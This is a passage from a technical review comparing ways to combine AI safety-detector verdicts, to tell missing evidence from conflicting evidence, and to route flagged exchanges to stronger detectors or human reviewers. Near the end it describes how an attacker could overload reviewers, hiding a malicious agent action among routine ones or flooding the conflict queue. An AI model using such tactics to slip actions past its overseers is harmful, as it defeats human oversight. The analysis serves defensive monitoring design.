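Other results are more favourable to EvidentialRAG. With thresholds of 0.50 and 0.80, it declined 28.4% of questions and made unsupported claims in 32.1% of responses. This is close to a matched comparison, and EvidentialRAG performed clearly better. Oddly, unsupported claims became rarer as the system answered more questions, and the paper doesn't explain why. On questions that required combining several consistent documents, EvidentialRAG declined 5.2% and Corrective RAG 12.5%, so EvidentialRAG does not simply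 decline more questions of every kind.

None of the three competitors fuses evidence by averaging. Comparisons within EvidentialRAG are therefore more useful, because they change only the rule.

| Fusion rule | Unsupported claims | Disagreement explained | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 45.6% | 31.2% | 0.195 |
| λ = 0 | 42.1% | 38.4% | 0.182 |
| λ = 0.3 | 37.5% | 46.2% | 0.145 |
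| λ = 0.6 | 34.8% | 51.2% | 0.122 |
| λ = 1, Yager's rule | 35.2% | 49.8% | 0.128 |

Hossain and colleagues accept that the difference between 0.6 and 1 is within the noise. Another variant, which they describe as simple evidence averaging, lacked the conflict-preserving rule and made unsupported claims in 47.2% of responses. This result is the clearest published evidence of an advantage for a belief-function rule over averaging.

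The advantage depends on how the system uses the result. The system chooses a response from the ignorance mass alone, so it can't react to conflict if the fusion rule removes conflict from that mass. In the opposed case, the ignorance mass is 0.053 under Dempster's rule and 0.10 when the evidence is averaged. With the default thresholds, both lead to a direct answer. A system that averaged the evidence but also checked κ could have explained the disagreement just as well. Hossain and colleagues compute the average conflict between passages, but only as a diagnostic.

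The single signal can also produce the wrong response. With λ at 0.6, the opposed case has an ignorance mass of 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.496, and the system correctly explains the disagreement. But two passages that weakly support the same answer, each with (0.3, 0, 0.7), have nearly the same ignorance mass, 0.49, so the system would prompt its language model to describe a nonexistent disagreement. Under Yager's rule, the opposed case reaches 0.82, so the system declines to answer, as it would if all the passages were irrelevant.

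### Sets of probabilities against distributions

Related experiments replace a single probability with a range. A credal set is a set of probability distributions considered possible. With only two possible answers, harmful or harmless, it is an interval for the probability of harm. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that ensembles whose members output intervals had lower calibration error and detected unfamiliar images better than ordinary ensembles and Bayesian networks. The benefit may have come from the difference in training, since the members learned to output intervals.

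Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, removed this confound by representing the same collection of predictions from each network or ensemble in two ways. The Bayesian version gave every prediction equal weight, while the credal version kept the lowest and highest probability for each class. They tried three measures of uncertainty per representation on six kinds of model, with ten runs of each. The table shows four of the six measures on the ten-class photographs that Sulc also used. The third column scores how much accuracy improves when the model declines its most uncertain cases, and the fourth is the AUROC for telling the photographs from images of street numbers.

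| Measure | Representation | Declining uncertain cases | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based disagreement | Bayesian | 0.981 | 0.766 |
| Distance between predictions | Bayesian | 0.982 | 0.817 |
| Range of possible entropies | credal | 0.976 | 0.780 |
| Generalised Hartley measure | credal | 0.982 | 0.830 |

On unfamiliar inputs, the best credal measure scores 0.013 higher than the best Bayesian one. Keeping the same representation but measuring disagreement by distance instead of entropy raises the score by 0.051. Wang and colleagues conclude that which representation is better depends on the measure. For services that already average an ensemble, changing the disagreement measure is an easier improvement than changing the representation.

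With two detectors and two answers, even the small difference disappears, because the width of the interval (the generalised Hartley measure) equals the gap between the two probabilities (the distance measure).

The credal construction also handles the worked cases badly, because it represents conflict as ignorance and ignorance as certainty about an even mix. Conflicting outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 give an interval from 0.05 to 0.95, equivalent to the masses (0.05, 0.05, 0.90). Two outputs of 0.5 from detectors with no evidence give an interval of zero width, equivalent to (0.5, 0.5, 0). Detectors that learn to output intervals directly may avoid this fault. Wang and colleagues left out evidential networks and random sets, which place mass on sets of answers, because no general method converts ordinary predictions into them.

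### The missing test on safety detectors

No published study appears to compare belief-function fusion with averaging on safety detectors. The nearest work combines detectors by fixed rules. *GLiGuard* (2026) lets a predicted harm category or jailbreak type override the main safe-or-unsafe verdict. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) assigns separate decisions to successive stages, such as input and output checks, instead of merging scores.

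An experiment could fill the gap with existing detectors. According to *RSafe* (2025), Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages and OpenAI's moderation service more than 40. Researchers could take English exchanges that several reviewers have labelled and translate them into a language that both detectors support, one that only OpenAI's service supports, and one that neither does. Translation keeps the content and the correct label fixed while removing evidence from one detector or both. Researchers could draw the opposed case from English exchanges on which the detectors confidently disagree, and the evenly mixed case from those on which the reviewers split. They would need to check that a detector performs at chance in an unsupported language, since it may have learned some of that language anyway.

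Experiments should compare belief-function methods, including Dempster's rule, Yager's rule, the cautious rule and cumulative fusion, with alternatives including linear and logit averages, logistic regression on the logits, and a table of past outcomes. For the belief-function methods, they should also store κ and the original ignorance masses. All methods should use the same labelled exchanges for tuning, and the test should include kinds of request missing from the tuning data.

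The fusion and averaging methods also need the same information about how unfamiliar an exchange is. If the ignorance masses come from counting similar labelled exchanges, the averaging methods should get that count as an input. Otherwise, a gain from the count would look like a gain from the fusion rule.

The experiments should measure accuracy and calibration, but the main measure should be how well each method distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence. Sulc tested unfamiliar and contested inputs separately, each against ordinary inputs, so a signal that rises for both could do well on both tests. Such a signal would have an AUROC close to 0.5 when the two kinds are compared directly. With 500 exchanges of each kind, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.014, so a difference of 0.05 between methods should be detectable.

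Experiments should compare belief-function fusion with an average stored alongside two other numbers, the gap between the detectors' logits and the count of similar examples. If the fused masses distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence no better than these three numbers do, a service can keep its average and log the other two.

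## When the distinction changes what to do with a flagged exchange

When a service only has to choose between blocking and releasing an exchange, there is a good argument for ignoring the difference between missing and conflicting evidence, because the expected loss from each choice depends only on the probability of harm. In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988) used the example of nuclear power plant failures to argue more generally that someone who is unsure what probability to give a single event should use the mean of the possible values if no further information is available.

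The argument is correct. Suppose the loss is 3 for a missed harm and 2 for a wrongful block. If the probability of harm is p, the expected loss is 3p for releasing and 2(1 − p) for blocking, so the service should block whenever p is above 0.4. At even prior odds, p is 0.5 in both the silent case and the opposed case, so the service should block in both, at an expected loss of 1.00. Knowing which case it faces would not change that decision.

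Howard's condition matters, though, because a service can usually get more information before it decides. It can run another detector, look up similar labelled exchanges or ask a human reviewer. The value of doing so depends on how far the new information could move the probability, which the mean alone does not show.

### What one more piece of evidence is worth

Beta(1, 1) and Beta(19, 19), which match the silent and opposed opinions in subjective logic, both have a mean of 0.5. Suppose the service can get one more unit of evidence, which is the correct label for another exchange of the same kind.

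| Starting point | If the label is "harmful" | If the label is "benign" | Expected cost before | Expected cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | p = 0.67, block | p = 0.33, release | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Beta(19, 19) | p = 0.51, block | p = 0.49, block | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The label is valuable from Beta(1, 1) because it can change the decision, but it has no value from Beta(19, 19), where the service blocks the exchange whichever label it gets. Changing that decision would take at least ten more labels, all benign, and the chance of getting ten benign labels in a row is about 1 in 400.

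Howard compares learning whether an event happens with learning its "definitive number", which is the number one would use as the event's probability if one knew it. For the service, this is the true share of such exchanges that are harmful. Learning whether the event happens must be worth at least as much as learning the number. Learning the exact share would save 0.40 from Beta(1, 1) but only about 0.02 from Beta(19, 19), while learning whether this particular exchange is harmful would save the full 1.00 from either. A reviewer who is always right is therefore equally valuable in both cases, and only the value of weaker evidence differs.

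If two detectors judging a single exchange contradict each other and their errors are independent, their likelihood ratios cancel and leave the probability at 0.5. A third independent detector then helps exactly as much as it would if the first two had been silent. If it is right 70% of the time, it lowers the expected loss from 1.00 to 0.75 in both cases.

A third detector helps more in the silent case than in the conflicting case only if it is less accurate on exchanges where the first two disagree. This is plausible, since strong detectors should rarely disagree on easy exchanges, and a third detector trained on the same labels may share one of their mistakes. If it is right no more than 60% of the time on such exchanges, its report can never make releasing the better choice, so running it doesn't help. Missing evidence is therefore a reason to run another detector. When strong evidence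 is balanced, another weak detector won't help, although a strong and independent one may.

Assuming even odds also overstates how useful more evidence is on ordinary traffic. When one exchange in a thousand is harmful, one strong "harmful" report raises the probability only to about 0.02, far below the 0.4 threshold for blocking. Running one more such detector on every exchange without evidence would therefore change no decisions. It becomes worthwhile when something else has already made the exchange suspicious, or when a missed harm is much worse than a wrongful block. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.01 and the same report is enough to justify blocking.

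### Choosing where to send an exchange

Most systems escalate the exchanges with the most uncertain scores. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, argue that this is a poor guide, because it ignores whether the next detector would do any better. They tested a cheap probe and a larger "expert" model on separating high-stakes conversations from low-stakes ones. They define the value of calling the expert as

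value = P_expert(correct label) − P_probe(correct label)

The system can't compute this value for a new conversation because it doesn't have the correct label. Pona and colleagues therefore trained a second probe to predict the value and called the expert only when the prediction passed a threshold.

In one example, the first probe correctly scored a report on a wrist scan at 0.05, meaning low-stakes. Routing by uncertainty sent the report to the expert, which wrongly scored it near 1. In another, a user asked how to damage someone's car, and the probe wrongly scored the conversation as low-stakes. Routing by uncertainty kept the probe's score, while routing by predicted value sent the conversation to the expert, which scored it correctly.

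When the expert could be called on at most 35% of conversations, routing by predicted value beat routing by uncertainty by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy. With an expert that was worse than the probe on average, the gains were 4.4 and 6.6 points. The system called this weaker expert on only about 35% of conversations even when the limit was 80%, because further calls did not help. The value predictions were rough, with a rank correlation with the true value of 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one.

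Pona and colleagues did not separate missing from conflicting evidence. Both would be natural inputs to this kind of predictor, and a service could test whether adding them improves its predictions.

Simple routing can also work well. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* evaluated 18 guard models on ten benchmarks. Its router sent an input from a guard with 2 billion parameters to one with 8 billion only when the smaller guard was uncertain. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the larger guard's, at 55% lower cost. This is a serious argument against a more elaborate record. A service with only one place to send uncertain exchanges has little reason to find out why they are uncertain.

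The distinction is useful when different kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a remedy for missing evidence. A language model acting as a judge first relies on its own knowledge. The system searches the web only if the model is not confident, then adds the results to the prompt and asks again. A search can supply a missing fact, but it won't settle whether a joke about a religion is acceptable.

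*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) builds this distinction into a system for handling seller appeals on a large shopping platform. One reviewer rejects an appeal, and a second re-examines it. The second often reverses the decision because of an additional check, such as confirming an invoice with the supplier, rather than better reasoning about the same documents. The system therefore separates cases where a check is missing from cases where the reviewers' findings conflict. When a check is missing, it can request specific information, such as the original purchase invoice, instead of approving or rejecting the appeal.

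A language model alone matched the human experts' decisions in 70.8% of cases. Modelling the checks and allowing requests for information raised this to 87.5%, and adding a searchable collection of past cases raised it to 95.8%. In production the figure was 96.3%. Du and colleagues introduced the first two changes together, so the gain of almost 17 points doesn't measure the value of the distinction alone. But the system is a working example of responding to missing evidence by requesting specific information.

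### When the problem is the policy

Two detectors may both interpret an exchange correctly and still give opposite verdicts because they apply different standards. More evidence about the exchange will not resolve the disagreement.

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label comes from conflicts of this kind. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, its developers trained some models to lean towards "unsafe" and others towards "safe", then gave the label to training examples on which the models conflicted. Operators can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The better mode depends on the benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter version, strict mode had an F1 score of 91.4 on the Aegis prompts, against 76.0 for loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation prompts, strict mode scored 68.8 and loose mode 81.3.

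Someone has to choose the policy, and that choice can decide thousands of similar exchanges at once. Sending each one to a human reviewer would mostly replace the detectors' inconsistency with the reviewers'.

Human review makes more sense when the policy is clear but its application to a particular exchange is not. The reviewer needs more than a merged score. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, sends a case to a human when its automatic judges reach materially different conclusions, when their confidence is low, or when the evidence fits more than one interpretation. The reviewer gets the disputed part of the conversation, the agent's actions, the state of the system before and after them, each judge's label and confidence, and a summary of why the judges disagree. The reviewer can then see whether one judge missed a fact or the judges applied different standards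 to the same facts.

### Two studies of contested comments

Two studies from October 2026 tested whether automatic signals can find comments on which people disagree. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave five copies of one language model different instructions, emphasising harm, context, community norms, free expression or law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove each of 1,000 comments and explained why. The comments came from a hate-speech collection that preserves individual human ratings.

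Wawer and Chudziak measured how similar the five explanations were, using a numerical representation of their meaning. They counted the verdicts as agreeing if at least four of the five matched. Combining the two measures gives four states.

| Explanations | Verdicts | Comments | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
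| Different | Disagree | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Disagree | 127 | 0.81 |

Their structural signal, based on these states, had an AUROC of 0.72 for identifying the quarter of comments on which humans disagreed most. Entropy of the votes alone scored 0.66, and a classifier trained on 200 labelled comments scored 0.73. The advantage depended on the different instructions. With five identical prompts, the method did slightly worse than measuring how much the explanations differed.

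Wawer and Chudziak interpret opposite verdicts with similar explanations as a sign of conflicting values, which calls for human judgement. They suggest that opposite verdicts with different explanations may reflect missing context, which better information could fix. This distinction would be useful, but their results support it only weakly. Among cases with opposite verdicts, human disagreement was nearly as high when the explanations differed as when they were similar, and they did not test whether adding context would resolve it.

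The table also shows that people disagreed much more about comments where the copies gave matching verdicts and similar explanations than about comments where the copies reached the same verdict for different reasons. This is a reason for caution about automation, because the first group should be the safest to decide automatically. That group has only 41 comments, so the difference may be chance, or five copies of one model may sometimes repeat the same mistake.

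Even the clearest conflicts can involve missing evidence. One comment accused "these people" of destroying everything "we" had built. The copies that emphasised harm and community norms voted to remove it, while those that emphasised free expression and law voted to keep it. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that the split could reflect competing values, but also that the comment alone didn't show who "these people" were.

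The second study, Karan Yadav's *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, compares a model's own confidence with the spread across attributes. The spread is high when the model is uncertain about several of six attributes, such as threats, insults and obscenity. The study's main test used one inexpensive model on 142,658 comments.

He tested how well these signals found comments on which human raters disagreed. He also tested how well they chose comments to escalate, with penalties of 5 for a missed toxic comment, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a human review. He scored the second test by the area under a curve of penalty against the share of comments that the system decides automatically, where a smaller area is better.

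| Signal | Finding human disagreement (AUROC, higher is better) | Avoiding costly errors (area, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Spread over six attributes | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.546 |

The model's confidence did not help find contested comments, and the spread barely helped avoid costly errors. At these costs, a calibrated system should remove any comment whose probability of toxicity is above 1/6 (about 0.17). When human raters split evenly, removal has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a human review, so escalation does not lower the expected cost. The comments worth escalating have probabilities near 0.17, and people mostly agree about them.

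The model's confidence worked partly by accident. The model was badly overconfident, and its raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a true rate of only 0.24, which happens to be near the threshold. Choosing the comments whose calibrated probabilities were nearest the threshold did equally well, at 0.504, while choosing those nearest 0.5 did worse than chance, at 0.554. Confidence was the best signal whenever a missed toxic comment was weighted at least three times as heavily as a wrongful removal, but the spread was best at a ratio of 2 to 1. The spread might well also be better at the ratio of 3 to 2 in the example above.

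The spread did not work on 7,599 comments from the hate-speech collection that Wawer and Chudziak used, where its AUROC for human disagreement fell to 0.52. According to Yadav, this happened because the six attributes no longer matched what people disagreed about. A service would need to choose attributes separately for malware, fraud and self-harm, and check each set against human reviewers.

Yadav also tested how well five safety guards separated toxic comments from others in a set of 435. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.57, Granite Guardian 0.59, WildGuard 0.72, and the larger and smaller versions of ShieldGemma 0.82 and 0.83. Granite Guardian had the lowest calibration error, 0.12, even though it barely separated the two groups, and Llama Guard 3 had the highest, 0.43. These guards look for clear policy violations, so borderline rudeness is an unfair test of their usual work.

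### Votes from different models

A cheaper way to find conflict is to ask several unrelated models for a verdict. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tried all 20 possible groups of three judges from a pool of six small language models. The judges assessed replies by five other models to 5,000 prompts. For comparison, three copies of one judge voted on the same replies. A much larger model provided the reference labels.

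Using different models as judges does not guarantee a better combined verdict. On replies by GLM-4-9B-Chat, the typical mixed group had higher precision than the three copies (52.5% against 43.6%) and raised false alarms on fewer harmless replies (3.5% against 5.4%). On replies by Qwen3-14B, the mixed group had lower precision (23.1% against 32.8%) and raised more false alarms (10.8% against 4.8%), though it caught more of the harmful replies (49.5% against 37.9%).

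The number of "harmful" votes was still informative, since the share of replies that were harmful rose with each additional vote. The paper proposes logging a reply with one such vote, escalating it with two and intervening most strictly with three. This is easy to operate, but the vote count doesn't show when evidence is missing. Chen and colleagues counted a judge's unreadable answer as "safe", so one "harmful" vote could mean either that the other two judges disagreed or that they gave no usable answer. Recording abstentions separately would fix this with almost no extra work.

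### A record with four fields

To act on these differences, a service could keep four numbers for each flagged exchange: support for harm, support for benign, ignorance, and conflict between detectors. The first three can come from cumulative fusion and add up to one. The fourth can be the largest degree of conflict between any two detectors, measured as in Jøsang's book. The next table lists these numbers and a suggested action for each worked case.

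| Situation | Harm | Benign | Ignorance | Conflict | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report "harmful" | 0.947 | 0 | 0.053 | 0 | Block |
| Both report "benign" | 0 | 0.947 | 0.053 | 0 | Release |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Run a detector that can process the input, or obtain the missing context |
| Opposed | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.73 | Run a strong, independent detector, or show a human both reports |
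| Evenly mixed | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0 | Apply a policy for this type of exchange, or ask the user about their purpose |

The last two rows differ only in the conflict field, so the first three fields are not enough to tell them apart. Ignorance and conflict also need separate fields because a single number that combines them, like the one Hossain and colleagues used for routing, can be the same for weak agreement and strong conflict.

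The record should supplement a calibrated probability of harm. The service should first compare that probability with its cost threshold, because cumulative fusion greatly overstates the probability of harm when harm is rare. It should use the record only if further evidence could change the decision and is worth gathering. The service could also fill the record's last two fields without belief functions, using a count of similar examples and the gap between logits.

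### What the record costs

A single score needs one threshold, but this table needs three: one for ignorance, one for conflict, and one for how close the two kinds of support must be to count as balanced. The best values may also differ by type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that disagreement between judges varied with the safety criterion, and that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe financial advice but better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. A service that set all three thresholds separately for ten types of harm would have thirty to tune, some of them on very few labelled conflicts.

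The conflict field will often be empty, because in a cascade like Anthropic's the second classifier runs on only about one exchange in twenty. The service should record conflict for the rest as unknown, since a zero would mean that both classifiers had run and their results didn't conflict. Running the second classifier on a small random sample of those exchanges would show how often a conflict goes unnoticed.

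Sending more exchanges to human reviewers can make the system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who checks a coding agent's actions. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a test set of 125 difficult actions, the best policy escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through.

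These figures come from an assumed fatigue curve rather than observations of real reviewers, but the risk is plausible and attackers could exploit it. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action among routine ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 of them were enough to get the malicious action approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed with fewer than about 100 routine actions. A conflict field could create a similar weakness, since an attacker could fill the review queue with harmless requests that set off only one of two detectors. The service would need to limit how many conflicts go to people and have a safe default for the rest.

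The most serious problem is that all four fields depend on each detector correctly reporting its own ignorance. Suppose one detector has good evidence of harm and reports (0.9, 0, 0.1), while another cannot process the language but still reports (0, 0.9, 0.1). The record shows a conflict of 0.73, so the service sends the exchange to a human when it needed a detector for that language. If neither detector can process the language and both still report (0, 0.9, 0.1), the record shows strong agreement on "benign" and the service releases the exchange.

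Ordinary calibration corrects only part of this. In *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, it reduced errors of 6–28% to below 2.5% in most cases, but those figures are benchmark averages and don't show whether a detector could process a particular input. Before using the record, a service should test each detector on inputs it is known to be unable to process and check that the ignorance field rises.
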